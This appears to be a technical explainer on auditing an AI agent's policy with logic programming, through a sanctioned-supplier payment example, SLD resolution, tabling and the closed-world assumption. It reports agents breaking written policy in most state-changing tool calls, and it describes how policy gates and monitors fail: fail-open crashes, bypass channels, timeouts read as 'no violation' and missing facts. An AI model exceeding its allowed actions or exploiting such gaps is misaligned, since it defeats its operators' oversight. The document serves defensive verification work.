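# Logical checks on whether an AI agent's rules entail forbidden actions

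## The question being asked and the logic needed to follow it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take actions such as sending payments, changing bookings and deleting files. The organisation that runs the agent normally has a written policy on which actions the agent may take. If someone writes the policy as logical rules and stores the relevant records as facts, a computer can work out whether the rules and facts together imply an action that the policy prohibits. The technique comes from logic programming, a field that dates from a 1974 article by Robert Kowalski and supplies the theory behind the programming language Prolog.

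The simpler alternative is to paste the policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this at a simulated airline service desk. Of the agent's tool calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke the policy clauses under test, and 36.8% still did so under a more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation. The agent ran on a model of 26 billion parameters, small by current standards, so these figures may not hold for the strongest systems. Such violations are why people want a check that does not depend on the model following its instructions.

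### A payment agent in eleven lines

Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Five rules and six facts describe its job:

```
pay(S,I)       :- invoice(I,S), approved(I).
approved(I)    :- signed(I,M), manager(M).
controls(A,B)  :- owns(A,B).
controls(A,C)  :- owns(A,B), controls(B,C).
violation(S,I) :- pay(S,I), controls(P,S), sanctioned(P).

invoice(i7,delta).    signed(i7,kim).       manager(kim).
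owns(acme,birch).     owns(birch,delta).    sanctioned(acme).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". A name in lower case, such as `delta` or `kim`, is a constant and stands for one particular thing. A capital letter is a variable, and a rule holds for every value of its variables. Words like `owns` and `signed` are predicates. A predicate applied to constants or variables is an atom, such as `controls(A,C)`. An atom with no variables, such as `owns(acme,birch)`, is a ground atom.

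In English the rules run as follows.

- The agent pays supplier S for invoice I if I is an invoice from S and I has approval.
- An invoice has approval if some person M signed it and M is a manager.
- A company controls any company it owns.
- If A owns B, and B controls C, then A controls C as well.
- There is a violation concerning supplier S and invoice I if the agent pays S for I, some party P controls S, and P is under sanctions.

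The fourth rule mentions `controls` on both sides. That recursion lets it follow a chain of ownership of any length.

*Introduction to Logic Programming* (Apt, 1987) gives the standard vocabulary. A definite clause is a rule with exactly one conclusion and only positive conditions, and a fact is a definite clause with no conditions. All eleven lines above are definite clauses, because none has "not" among its conditions or "or" in its conclusion. Together they form the rule base, which is everything an audit reasons from. Prolog uses nearly the same format. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) lists Horn clauses, a slightly wider family that includes definite clauses, as the language's basic means of writing both knowledge bases and queries.

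A query is an atom, or several atoms joined by "and", used to test whether it follows from the rule base and for which values of its variables. The violation query here, `violation(S,I)`, tests whether a violation follows for some supplier `S` and invoice `I`.

A statement follows from a rule base, or is entailed by it, if the statement is true in every situation in which the whole rule base is true. Apt defines this using models. A model of a set of sentences is an interpretation of the symbols that makes every sentence in the set true, and one set implies another if every model of the first is also a model of the second. In any situation in which the eleven lines hold, Kim is a manager and signed i7, so i7 has approval. It is an invoice from delta, so the agent pays delta. Birch owns delta and therefore controls it. Acme owns birch and therefore controls delta too, and acme is under sanctions.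 So `violation(delta,i7)` is true in every such situation, and the rule base entails it.

By contrast, the rule base does not entail `violation(birch,i7)`. That statement is false in some situations that fit all eleven lines and true in others, such as one in which birch is a second issuer of the same invoice. A statement that is not entailed may therefore still be true, which causes much of the difficulty in using these checks.

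Apt also distinguishes two readings of a rule. The declarative reading is that the conclusion is true if the conditions are true, while the procedural reading is that the conclusion can be solved by solving each condition. The procedural reading lets a machine answer queries by a method called SLD resolution, which starts from the query and works backwards through the rules, filling in variables as it goes.

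Entailment depends on the rules as written, and these rules contain a mistake. The last rule applies only when a sanctioned party *controls* the supplier. Nothing in the rule base makes a company control itself, so if acme sent an invoice directly and kim signed it, the agent would pay a sanctioned company and the rules would not entail a violation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor that checks agents' actions against logical rules, treats the policy's correctness as a separate responsibility of whoever writes it, because enforcement cannot recover a condition they leave out.

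### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask three questions about this rule base, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

*Does a violation follow from the facts recorded now?* Here it does, with S = delta and I = i7. The answer depends only on the eleven lines.

The violation query can fail even when the rules entail the payment. The derivation above uses all six facts, so deleting any one of them makes the query fail. Without `invoice(i7,delta)`, `signed(i7,kim)` or `manager(kim)`, the rules no longer entail the payment, and delta gets no money. If either ownership fact or `sanctioned(acme)` is missing, the rules still entail the payment but no longer entail the violation. For example, if a clerk never entered birch's purchase of delta, delta is paid and the check finds no violation.

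How to read a clean result depends on an assumption about the records that Raymond Reiter formulated for databases. Whatever cannot be derived from the rule base counts as false under the closed-world assumption, while whatever can be neither derived nor refuted counts as unknown under the open-world assumption. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) illustrates the closed reading with an airline example, in which someone who finds no entry for a flight between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not make that connection. In his other example, a database has four teachers and lists two of them as teaching student B. The closed reading gives the other two as the answer to "Who does not teach B?" The open reading gives nobody, since the database contains no statement that anyone does *not* teach B.

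Reiter's practical argument for the closed reading is that negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones, so writing them all down may be unfeasible. Negative facts are the large majority even in the small payment example, where nine predicates and five constants make 165 possible ground atoms. Six are recorded facts and another six follow from the rules, which leaves 153 to be listed as false, many of them absurd, like `manager(i7)`. But the closed reading presumes, in Reiter's words, "total knowledge about the domain being represented", which he thought most applications warranted. For the payment agent, that assumption seems reasonable for invoices and signatures, which the company produces itself, but much less so for ownership, where the company depends on outside registries and other people's honesty.

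The same facts can support different conclusions. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a software service that has passed its unit tests and whose record contains nothing about deployment approval. The service lacks approval if the list of approvals is complete, but if the list may have gaps, whether it has approval is unknown.

Whether a violation could follow under facts not yet recorded depends only on the rules. For the payment agent it could, because the rule for `pay` has no condition on ownership or sanctions, so any signed invoice from a subsidiary of a sanctioned company is enough to produce a violation. This would remain true even if daily checks of the records came back clean for a year. Ruling out a violation under all possible facts would require rewriting the rule. Such gaps are hard to spot at a glance in larger policies, and Palumbo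 and colleagues note that the analyses that look for them before deployment are not always complete for fully recursive policies.

### Where the rules stand in relation to the agent

The example so far has assumed that what the rules entail is related to what the agent does. That depends on how the builders connected the two.

Rules can produce the actions. For example, a program might run the query `pay(S,I)` every evening and send each answer to the bank as a payment order. If no other code can reach the bank, the agent pays exactly what the rules entail. An entailed violation is then a prediction of what the agent will do, so delta will be paid tonight unless somebody runs the violation query first and stops the order.

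Rules can also be used to check actions that something else proposes. Suppose a language model reads the mail, infers that delta is owed money and issues a payment call. A gate, which is a separate program between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call. The gate might let the call through only if `pay(delta,i7)` follows and `violation(delta,i7)` does not, and in this case it would block the call. *LedgerAgent* (2026) divides the work this way, with the model handling progress on the task and the gate only checking whether a proposed action fits the recorded state and the encoded policy. Entailment then no longer determines what the agent tries to do, but it limits which actions take effect, and those are usually what the policy is about.

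A gate of this kind doesn't require an explanation of how the model works. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, and claim a formal guarantee for their monitor on two conditions. Every action that the policy covers must pass through the monitor before it has any outside effect, and the facts supplied to the monitor must describe events faithfully. Both conditions depend on engineering outside the logic. A payment channel that bypasses the gate would violate the first, and the forgotten ownership entry would violate the second. The implementation in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) is also "fail-open", meaning that if a gate crashes, the harness records the error and lets the original call run so as not to block legitimate work. That may be sensible, but it means a completed action doesn't prove that the check approved it.

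The case is different when rules only describe a neural model. Suppose the payment agent is a trained network, and a researcher who has studied its past decisions reports that it pays when a manager has signed. An auditor can run the violation query on the researcher's rules and get a valid answer. But the network computes its outputs from its weights, not from the rules, so the answer holds for the network only as far as the rules describe it accurately.

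There is decent evidence that such descriptions fall short. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to methods that extract rules after training. In *NeuroRule* (2026), rule sets evolved to imitate neural networks mostly levelled off slightly below the networks' accuracy on familiar data. On data unlike the training set, the rules were more accurate than the networks. This makes the rules more useful in their own right but less suitable for auditing the networks, since the two must disagree on some inputs. Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports that fairly simple rules approximate some internal features reasonably well, but that other features are hard to describe concisely.

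*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of extracted rules consistent if some network could satisfy all of them, and exhaustive if they allow at most one output for each input. A rule set can be true of a network without being exhaustive. It then allows more than one output for some input, and the forbidden action may be one of those outputs.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* also describes an exception. If every neuron in a network meets a certain condition, the network corresponds exactly to a logical formula, so what the formula entails constrains the network's behaviour. Such a network belongs with the rules that produce actions, even though its builders arrived at it by training.

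### What makes the check auditable, and what counts as evidence

An outsider can verify the result of a violation query if the premises are stated, the result is repeatable and the proof can be inspected. For the payment agent, the premises are the eleven lines, and an auditor who doubts the result can ask for the registry extract that supports `owns(birch,delta)`.

Repeatability comes from the method of evaluation. *Reason Less, Verify More* defines a gate as a deterministic function of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, with no calls to a language model, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. Commercially hosted language models can vary from run to run even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so Belardinelli and colleagues repeated their main experiments three times. They found only small variation.

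The proof is the series of steps from kim's signature and acme's holdings to the violation, with the rule used at each step. The monitor of Palumbo and colleagues can return such a trace when it blocks an action. A trace is more useful than a verdict alone because a person who disagrees has to identify the wrong step.

Claims about these checks rest on theorems, controlled experiments and deployed systems. A theorem covers every rule base of the stated form, whatever its size. For example, Apt's soundness theorem, which he credits to Keith Clark, guarantees that definite clauses entail any answer SLD resolution finds from them. It doesn't establish whether a fact in the rule base, such as acme owning birch, is true.

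Controlled experiments can examine what theorems leave out, chiefly how language models behave. Belardinelli and colleagues gave models the same facts, rules and target statement three times, changing only the instruction on how to interpret missing information. A model's failure to adjust its answer therefore suggests trouble with that instruction rather than with the difficulty of the rules. They tested six model configurations on small, generated rule bases. How far the results apply to other models or to a real company's records is a matter of judgement.

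Deployed systems, such as legislation written as executable rules or the access policies of cloud services, show whether people can maintain a rule base for years and what goes wrong when they try. They are weaker evidence of how many violations the rules prevent, because operators seldom run the same service without the rules for comparison.

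## Theory: what a successful query proves

When a violation query succeeds, the engine has built a proof of the violation. For rule bases made of definite clauses, such as the payment agent's, theorems establish that the rules entail every violation the proof method derives, and that the method can find a proof of every violation the rules entail. Both results assume a faithful implementation and a thorough search, and Prolog's default settings can violate both assumptions.

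### Matching a goal to a rule

An engine can use a rule to prove a goal only if the rule's conclusion matches that goal. Unification matches the two expressions by finding values for their variables that make them identical. J. A. Robinson published the standard algorithm in 1965, and Giesl's *Logic Programming* (2022) sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Start with an empty substitution, in which no variable has a value.
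2. Apply the substitution to both expressions. If they are now identical, stop and return the substitution.
3. Otherwise, read both expressions from left to right until they differ.
4. If neither has a variable at that place, stop. The expressions clash and nothing can unify them.
5. If one has a variable X there and the other has a larger term that contains X, stop with a failure. This test is the occurs check.
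6. Otherwise, give the variable the value found in the other expression, add this to the substitution and return to step 2.

To match `invoice(I,S)` with `invoice(i7,delta)`, an engine first gives `I` the value `i7` and then gives `S` the value `delta`, which makes the two identical. It cannot match `sanctioned(birch)` with `sanctioned(acme)`, because constants must match exactly. For the same reason, it treats `acme` and `acme_ltd` as different companies. The exception is the "soft" unification used in some learned systems, which accepts near matches.

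The algorithm always stops, because each pass through step 6 eliminates one variable. It also returns the most general unifier, meaning that every other unifier can be obtained from it by filling in further values. For example, the goal `controls(P,delta)` unifies with the rule conclusion `controls(A,C)` by setting A to P and C to delta. Setting A and P to birch would also make the two identical, but it would commit the search to birch before the rules required it. Giesl proves that the result is most general by showing that any unifier must make the variable in step 6 equal to the term opposite it, so the algorithm never excludes a solution.

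The occurs check matters once rules contain nested terms. Suppose a company writes these two lines:

```
countersigns(boss(X),X).
self_approval :- countersigns(Y,Y).
```

The term `boss(X)` stands for X's boss. The first line means that everyone's boss countersigns their requests, and the second means that self-approval occurs if somebody countersigns their own. To prove `self_approval`, an engine must unify `countersigns(Y,Y)` with `countersigns(boss(X),X)`. It sets Y to `boss(X)`, then tries to make `boss(X)` equal to X, and the occurs check stops it. This is the right result because both lines can be true without any self-approval, as in an endless hierarchy where nobody is their own boss.

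Most Prolog systems skip the check by default to save time. They then set X to `boss(X)`, a term that contains itself, and report a self-approval that the rules don't entail. Here the error is a false alarm, but the same error in a permission rule could approve a forbidden action. The payment agent's rules can't cause this error because they have no nested terms, so a variable can only be matched with a constant or another variable.

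### The violation query in full

SLD resolution keeps a list of goals. At each step it selects one goal, finds a line whose conclusion unifies with that goal, and replaces the goal with the line's conditions. A fact has no conditions, so it removes the goal. The proof is complete when the list is empty. Before each use of a rule, the engine gives the rule's variables fresh names, so that the `B` in one use is separate from the `B` in another.

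Prolog selects the leftmost goal and tries the lines from top to bottom. On the payment agent's rule base, `violation(S,I)` runs like this:

| Step | Line used | Values set | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | `violation(S,I)` |
| 1 | rule for `violation` | | `pay(S,I), controls(P,S), sanctioned(P)` |
| 2 | rule for `pay` | | `invoice(I,S), approved(I), controls(P,S), sanctioned(P)` |
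| 3 | `invoice(i7,delta)` | I = i7, S = delta | `approved(i7), controls(P,delta), sanctioned(P)` |
| 4 | rule for `approved` | | `signed(i7,M), manager(M), controls(P,delta), sanctioned(P)` |
| 5 | `signed(i7,kim)` | M = kim | `manager(kim), controls(P,delta), sanctioned(P)` |
| 6 | `manager(kim)` | | `controls(P,delta), sanctioned(P)` |
| 7 | first rule for `controls` | | `owns(P,delta), sanctioned(P)` |
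| 8 | `owns(birch,delta)` | P = birch | `sanctioned(birch)` |

This is a dead end because the only line about sanctions, `sanctioned(acme)`, does not match `sanctioned(birch)`. The engine now backtracks, undoing its latest choices until it reaches one with an untried alternative. No other ownership fact ends in `delta`, so it drops P = birch and returns to the goals remaining after step 6, where it tries the second rule for `controls`.

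| Step | Line used | Values set | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7′ | second rule for `controls` | | `owns(P,B), controls(B,delta), sanctioned(P)` |
| 8′ | `owns(acme,birch)` | P = acme, B = birch | `controls(birch,delta), sanctioned(acme)` |
| 9′ | first rule for `controls` | | `owns(birch,delta), sanctioned(acme)` |
| 10′ | `owns(birch,delta)` | | `sanctioned(acme)` |
| 11′ | `sanctioned(acme)` | | none |

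The engine combines the substitutions along the successful path but reports only the values of the query's own variables, S = delta and I = i7. It drops P = acme, the name an investigator would want first, which is one reason to keep the whole proof and not only the answer.

Logicians describe the same steps as a proof by contradiction. The engine starts by assuming that there is no violation for any S and I. Each step derives another denial from the one before, and an empty list of goals is a contradiction. The assumption is therefore false, and the substitutions show which S and I give a violation. The argument doesn't need the closed-world assumption, so a successful query means the same thing whether or not the records are complete.

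### Why entailment and derivation agree

Kowalski's *Predicate Logic as Programming Language* (1974) proposed running proofs of this kind as programs. He argued that logic as a programming language has "no features which are meaningful only in machine terms", which also lets an auditor read a derivation. Whether the derivation is reliable depends on soundness and completeness.

Soundness means that the rule base entails every derived answer. The proof is by induction on the number of steps in the derivation. If a single step empties the list of goals, the goal is an instance of a fact, so it holds whenever the facts hold. In a longer derivation, the first step replaces a goal with the conditions of a rule. The remaining derivation is shorter, so by the induction hypothesis the rule base entails those conditions. The goal then follows from the rule.

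Completeness is the converse property that if the rule base entails an answer, some SLD derivation finds it. This is easiest to see by working forwards from an empty set. Each round adds every ground atom that some line yields from the atoms already present. For the payment agent, the rounds go as follows.

- Round 1 adds the six recorded facts.
- Round 2 adds `approved(i7)`, `controls(acme,birch)` and `controls(birch,delta)`.
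- Round 3 adds `pay(delta,i7)` and `controls(acme,delta)`.
- Round 4 adds `violation(delta,i7)`.
- Round 5 adds nothing, so the process stops with twelve atoms.

A set that another round leaves unchanged is called a fixpoint, and these twelve atoms form the smallest one. They are also the least model of the rule base, meaning that they describe a situation in which all eleven lines are true, and every other such situation includes them. For definite clauses, a ground atom therefore follows from the rule base exactly when it belongs to the least model, so checking this one situation is enough.

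The rounds also supply the missing derivations. An atom from round 1 is an instance of a fact, so one SLD step proves it. An atom from a later round is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions all appeared in earlier rounds. If each condition already has a derivation, applying the rule and then following those derivations proves the atom. This covers `violation(delta,i7)`, where the supplier and invoice are known in advance. Giesl extends the result to `violation(S,I)` with a "lifting" argument. A most general unifier binds variables only as far as needed to make the terms match, so each step of the proof with known values has a counterpart in a proof with variables, and the answer found is at least as general.

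In *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language* (1976), van Emden and Kowalski defined the step-by-step meaning and the fixpoint meaning of logic programs. They concluded that the step-by-step meaning is part of proof theory and the fixpoint meaning is a special case of model theory. Apt and van Emden's *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming* (1982) developed the fixpoint approach further, including for queries that fail.

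These results depend on the rules being definite clauses. If a record shows only that kim or lee signed an invoice, there is no least model, because one model contains only kim's signature and another contains only lee's. The backward method can also miss contradictions. Giesl gives an example with four clauses: "p or q", "not p or q", "p or not q" and "not p or not q". Together they are contradictory, but a method that must always combine its latest result with one of the original clauses, as SLD resolution does, never derives the contradiction. Policy authors who need "or" in a conclusion have to use a stronger and usually slower method.

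### How Prolog can miss an entailed violation

Completeness guarantees that a derivation exists, but a given engine may not find it. Prolog, for example, explores one line of search to its end before trying the next, so if one line never ends, Prolog never reaches the rest.

Cyclic ownership is enough to cause this. Companies do sometimes hold shares in each other, so suppose that delta acquires a stake in birch and that the registry lists the facts in this order:

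```
owns(birch,delta).    owns(delta,birch).    owns(acme,birch).
```

The rules still entail the violation, since acme still controls delta through birch. The search reaches `controls(P,delta), sanctioned(P)` as before, tries P = birch and fails. It then moves to the second rule for `controls`, where the first ownership fact again gives P = birch and leaves the goal `controls(delta,delta)`. The engine looks up what delta owns, finds birch and tries `controls(birch,delta)`. This succeeds, but birch is not under sanctions, so the engine backtracks and looks for a longer chain from birch to delta. It finds one by going round the circle again, fails at the same point and repeats this forever, so it never tries `owns(acme,birch)` as the start of a chain.

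If acme's fact came first in the list, Prolog would report the violation immediately, then repeat it each time it was asked for another answer. The order of the lines doesn't change what they entail, but here it determines whether Prolog finds the violation. The danger is greatest in a gate with a time limit, because a gate that treats a timeout as "no violation found" will let the payment through.

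Tabling fixes this by keeping a table of the goals the engine has started on and the answers found for each. When a goal comes up again, the engine uses the answers already in the table instead of expanding the goal again. It then continues elsewhere and returns if new answers arrive. In the cyclic case, the engine no longer repeats the cycle when `controls(delta,delta)` appears a second time, so it goes on to `owns(acme,birch)`. Its finished table for `controls(P,delta)` lists birch, delta and acme, and the sanctions condition then selects acme. Several Prolog systems offer tabling, but the programmer normally has to request it for each predicate.

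Many Datalog engines work forwards in rounds, which also avoids the problem. The cycle adds a few more `controls` atoms, and then the rounds stop.

### Which rule bases always give an answer

Tabling relies on goals eventually repeating, but goals with nested terms may never repeat. Suppose a policy contains only the rule `escalated(X) :- escalated(boss(X))`, meaning that a matter is escalated for X if it is escalated for X's boss. The query `escalated(kim)` leads to `escalated(boss(kim))`, then to `escalated(boss(boss(kim)))`, and so on. Every goal is new, so tabling never stops the search.

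A person can see that this query will never succeed, and a more sophisticated engine could detect the pattern, but no engine can do so for every rule base. Giesl shows that definite clauses with nested terms can express any computable function, so an engine that always answered could determine whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. If the rules entail the violation, a search that gives every branch its turn will eventually derive it. If they don't, the search may run forever, and an auditor who is still waiting can't tell which case applies.

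Datalog removes the difficulty by banning nested terms. A finite set of facts and rules contains finitely many constants, so without nested terms there are finitely many ground atoms to derive. Each round before the last adds at least one new atom, so the process must stop. The payment example has 165 ground atoms to derive and stops after twelve rounds.

The amount of work is also predictable. With n constants, a rule with three variables has n³ instances. Two of the payment agent's rules have three variables and the other three have two, so there are 2n³ + 3n² instances, or 325 for the five constants in the example. With 1,000 constants there would be about two billion. Practical engines usually do far less work because they look up matching facts instead of going through every instance. The exponent comes from the rules and does not change as the records grow, so for a fixed set of rules,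 the time needed is polynomial in the number of facts.

| Rule base | Does some method always answer? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Definite clauses without variables | Yes | Polynomial |
| Datalog, fixed rules, growing facts | Yes | Polynomial (complete for the class P) |
| Datalog, rules and facts both growing | Yes | Exponential (complete for EXPTIME) |
| Definite clauses with nested terms | No | No limit |

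"Complete" here means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. The third row should concern anyone who generates large rule sets automatically, since a single rule with twenty variables has n²⁰ instances. Written company policies tend to have short rules and many records, so they are closer to the second row. This is a good reason to use Datalog for a policy that doesn't need nested terms.

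### The proof tree as an audit record

The successful path of a query can be rearranged as a tree. For the payment agent, it looks like this:

```
violation(delta,i7)              rule for violation
  pay(delta,i7)                  rule for pay
    invoice(i7,delta)            fact
    approved(i7)                 rule for approved
      signed(i7,kim)             fact
      manager(kim)               fact
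  controls(acme,delta)           second rule for controls
    owns(acme,birch)             fact
    controls(birch,delta)        first rule for controls
      owns(birch,delta)          fact
  sanctioned(acme)               fact
```

An exercise in Jean Gallier's textbook chapter *SLD-Resolution And Logic Programming (PROLOG)* defines such trees for rules without variables. Each entry must be a fact or have directly below it exactly the conditions of a rule whose conclusion is that entry. If the rule has variables, a single set of values for them must make the rule match both the entry and those directly below it.

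This makes the proof much easier to check than to find. The proof omits the dead end at `sanctioned(birch)`, and a reviewer can compare each of the eleven entries with one line of the rule base. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the engine, or even know which one produced the tree. A short independent program can do the same comparison and would catch an engine that skipped the occurs check, because no finite tree for `self_approval` passes the comparison. Proofs in large rule bases may use the same intermediate result many times, but if the log stores each derived atom once, a Datalog proof never needs more entries than there are ground atoms.

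An investigator can also use the tree to identify which records to request, which are those behind its six facts. The tree can't establish that those facts are true. If somebody enters `sanctioned(acme)` by mistake, the engine will produce a valid proof of a violation that never happened.

A valid tree also doesn't prove that the rules express the right policy. Gallier similarly argues that a logic program is correct only relative to a meaning that somebody has to define independently of the program, so he disputes the claim that such programs are obviously correct because they "express" what they should satisfy. A reviewer who reads only this tree would have no reason to notice that the rules miss an invoice sent by acme itself, because that gap never appears in a successful proof.

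A single tree also gives only one set of grounds. If a second sanctioned company controlled delta, removing acme from the sanctions list would invalidate this tree but leave the violation in place. An auditor who wants to know whether a correction clears the supplier has to run the query again.

### What happens when new facts arrive

If no rule contains "not", a derived violation can still be derived after any facts are added. Every line that the tree uses is still in the rule base, so every entry still passes the comparison. Giesl calls the general property monotonicity, meaning that a round that starts with more atoms never produces fewer, so adding facts never removes an atom from the least model.

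When records are incomplete, an auditor using this kind of query can stop at the first violation without waiting for the remaining registry extracts, because nothing in them could undo the result. If the query finds no violation, the missing facts could still be hiding one.

The property covers additions only. If the authorities lift the sanctions on acme, somebody has to delete `sanctioned(acme)`. Adding `delisted(acme)` would have no effect, since no rule mentions it. Adding the condition `not delisted(P)` to the violation rule would make such a fact count, but the guarantee would no longer hold. A violation derived on Monday could disappear on Tuesday because a clerk recorded one more fact, even if no existing record changed. Real policies contain many such exceptions, so an auditor should check the rules for them before treating a derived violation as final.

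### A proof about the log of refused actions

A proof tree is useful only if the system keeps it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves a guarantee about the record for an agent design called Agentic Redux. The proof uses the typed lambda calculus, a formal model of programs, rather than logic programming, but the design resembles a gate.

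In this design, a human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in a field. A language model then helps turn it into agent roles and invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state of the system. Each agent sees only its own part of the data and can only propose actions. A "meta-agent", which is ordinary checking code, works out the state a proposed action would produce and tests it against the invariants in a fixed order. If all the invariants hold, it makes the change. At the first failure, it stops and either rejects the proposal or passes it to a human.

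One of Sterling's two applications is billing for drug tests under an Arizona health programme. A patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days can have three detailed tests in 90 days, while a patient within 30 days of a positive result can have one every seven days. In his example, a patient has a detailed test on 23 March and fails a cheaper screening test on 26 March, which moves him to the seven-day limit. The programme therefore doesn't cover a detailed test ordered that day to confirm the result. A billing agent that still has the old limit would propose the claim, and the meta-agent, which has the current data, can refuse it.

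Sterling's audit theorem is that every decision by the meta-agent to approve, reject or escalate a proposal adds exactly one entry to the log, with the action and the time. If the meta-agent rejects or escalates, the entry also contains the invariant that failed and a message. No other kind of step writes to the log, and nothing alters an entry afterwards. The proof goes through each kind of step the system can take, and it is short because the same function decides on an action and writes the entry. A companion theorem shows that if the first state satisfies the invariants, so does every later one, whatever the agents propose.

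An auditor would need to know the guarantee's limits. If an action breaks several invariants, the log entry names only the one listed first. The system will enforce an invariant even if it misstates the real policy. Humans who decide escalated cases can approve changes that break the invariants, although the log records those decisions too. The theorems are about the mathematical model, and real software has bugs, so Sterling recommends an additional monitoring layer.

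The proofs deserve an independent check. Sterling discloses that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains them, and that he caught errors in earlier versions. At least one inconsistency remains. According to one passage, the type safety theorem rules out executions that get stuck, but the theorem as stated allows them. The audit theorem doesn't depend on this point, and its argument is simple enough to follow by hand.

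Approved actions leave less evidence than blocked ones. Sterling's description of the design includes a log entry with proof that all invariants hold, but in the formal definition the reason field is empty when the meta-agent approves. An auditor could still reconstruct the evidence by replaying the logged changes in order from the initial state and testing the invariants after each one. The payment agent's gate also provides less evidence for approvals. It can attach a proof tree when it blocks a payment because of a violation. When it allows a payment, it can attach a tree for `pay(S,I)`, but its only evidence that there is no violation is a failed query.

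## Theory: what a failed query proves

A failed violation query supports a weaker conclusion than a successful one, because it shows only that the engine found no derivation. To conclude that there is no violation, an auditor also has to assume that the search was exhaustive and the records are complete.

### Deleting one record

Suppose the clerk never entered `owns(acme,birch)`, which leaves ten lines. The query `violation(S,I)` matches delta's invoice and kim's signature as before and reaches the goals `controls(P,delta), sanctioned(P)`. The engine then has three branches to try.

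| Rules used for `controls` | Values set | Goal that matches no line |
|---|---|---|
| first rule | P = birch | `sanctioned(birch)` |
| second rule, then first | P = birch, B = delta | `owns(delta,delta)` |
| second rule, then second again | P = birch, B = delta | `owns(delta,B1)` |

The query fails because there is no other invoice, signature or manager to try, but the agent still pays delta. This is a finite failure, meaning that every branch of the search ends without success.

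The engine has established that no derivation of `violation(delta,i7)` exists from these ten lines. Since SLD resolution is complete, the lines do not entail it. But they don't entail its negation either. *Logic, Programming and Prolog* (Nilsson and Małuszyński, 1995) points out that definite clauses never entail a negative statement, because they are all satisfied when every ground atom is true. For the payment agent, even `manager(i7)` would hold in that situation. The ten lines also fit a more realistic situation, in which acme owns birch but the clerk failed to record it, and the violation is real.

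Even the weaker conclusion requires an exhaustive search. A timeout doesn't count as a failure. Programmers can also shorten a Prolog search with the cut, written `!`, which makes the engine keep the first solution it finds and discard the alternatives. Suppose a programmer believes that each company has one owner and writes `owner(P,S) :- owns(P,S), !`. If delta has two owners, a query for sanctioned owners of delta will test only the one listed first, and it may fail even though the other is under sanctions. Nilsson and Małuszyński give a similar example about proud fathers of newborns. The cut stops the search at a man's first listed child, who is not the newborn, so Prolog reports that he isn't proud.

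### The closed-world assumption

Reiter formally defines the closed-world assumption as adding to the database the negation of every ground atom it does not entail. The answers to a query are whatever follows from the database and these negations together.

For the payment agent, deleting the ownership record raises the number of negations from 153 to 157. The four new ones are that acme does not own birch, that acme does not control birch, that acme does not control delta, and that there is no violation concerning delta and i7. The first is a claim about the world based on the clerk's omission, and the other three depend on that claim.

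An engine doesn't need to store these negations. Reiter proved that if adding them causes no contradiction, a query about a single positive atom has the same answers under the open and closed readings. He then used set operations to reduce more complicated queries to such atoms. In his teacher example, an engine can find who does not teach student B by taking the list of all teachers and removing those who do. The violation query is a positive atom, so the engine returns the same empty list under either reading. Concluding from that list that there are no violations relies on the closed-world assumption.

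Another of Reiter's theorems affects how to write a prohibition. It shows that removing all purely negative clauses, which have no positive conclusion, from a consistent database of Horn clauses leaves every closed-world answer unchanged. A company might add such a clause, "it is never the case that the agent pays a supplier and the supplier is under sanctions", but this would not remove any payment from the query's answers. The company needs a rule that derives `violation`, as in the running example, or a separate test of whether the payments contradict the sentence.

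The closed-world assumption can also create contradictions. In the earlier case, the record shows only that kim or lee signed an invoice, say i8. The database entails neither `signed(i8,kim)` nor `signed(i8,lee)`, so the assumption adds the negation of both. These negations contradict "kim or lee signed i8", and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including every possible violation and its absence. Reiter gave this example in the abstract form "Pa or Pb". He knew of no exact test for which databases stay consistent under the assumption, but he proved that every consistent Horn database does, which covers any rule base made of definite clauses.

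### Negation as failure and program completion

The closed-world assumption allows the conclusion "not p" only if no proof of p exists, but an engine can only report that its search for a proof has ended. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) proposed a rule based on the search, under which "not p" is inferred if every possible proof of p fails.

The closed-world assumption and Clark's rule can give different results. If someone adds the trivially true rule `controls(A,B) :- controls(A,B)`, nothing new follows from the rule base, so the closed-world assumption still gives "no violation". But a search that uses the new rule can loop forever, so the query no longer fails finitely and Clark's rule doesn't apply.

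Clark also explained why inferring a negative from a failed search is legitimate. He argued that people who write rules for a predicate usually intend them as its full definition. "If" in a rule then means "if and only if", and replacing one with the other gives the completion of the program, a construction that Nilsson and Małuszyński describe in three steps.

1. Move any constants out of the conclusion and into the conditions, so that `owns(birch,delta)` becomes "X owns Y if X = birch and Y = delta".
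2. Join all the rules for a predicate with "or" and replace "if" with "if and only if". A predicate with no rules becomes false for all values.
3. Add axioms for equality, including that different constants stand for different things.

After the deletion, the completions of `owns` and `controls` are:

```
owns(X,Y)      <->  X = birch and Y = delta
controls(X,Z)  <->  owns(X,Z)
                    or, for some B, owns(X,B) and controls(B,Z)
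```

These sentences allow an ordinary proof that there is no violation. The completion of `violation` requires a sanctioned party that controls the supplier, and the completion of `sanctioned` makes acme the only candidate. Acme must own something to control anything. By the first line above, only birch owns anything, and acme is not birch. So acme controls nobody, and there is no violation.

The proof is valid, and it makes the assumptions visible. One is that birch's holding in delta is the only shareholding in existence, which is false in the real world. Another is that acme and birch are different companies, which would be false if birch were a trading name of acme. An auditor who checks only whether the ownership list is complete might miss the second assumption.

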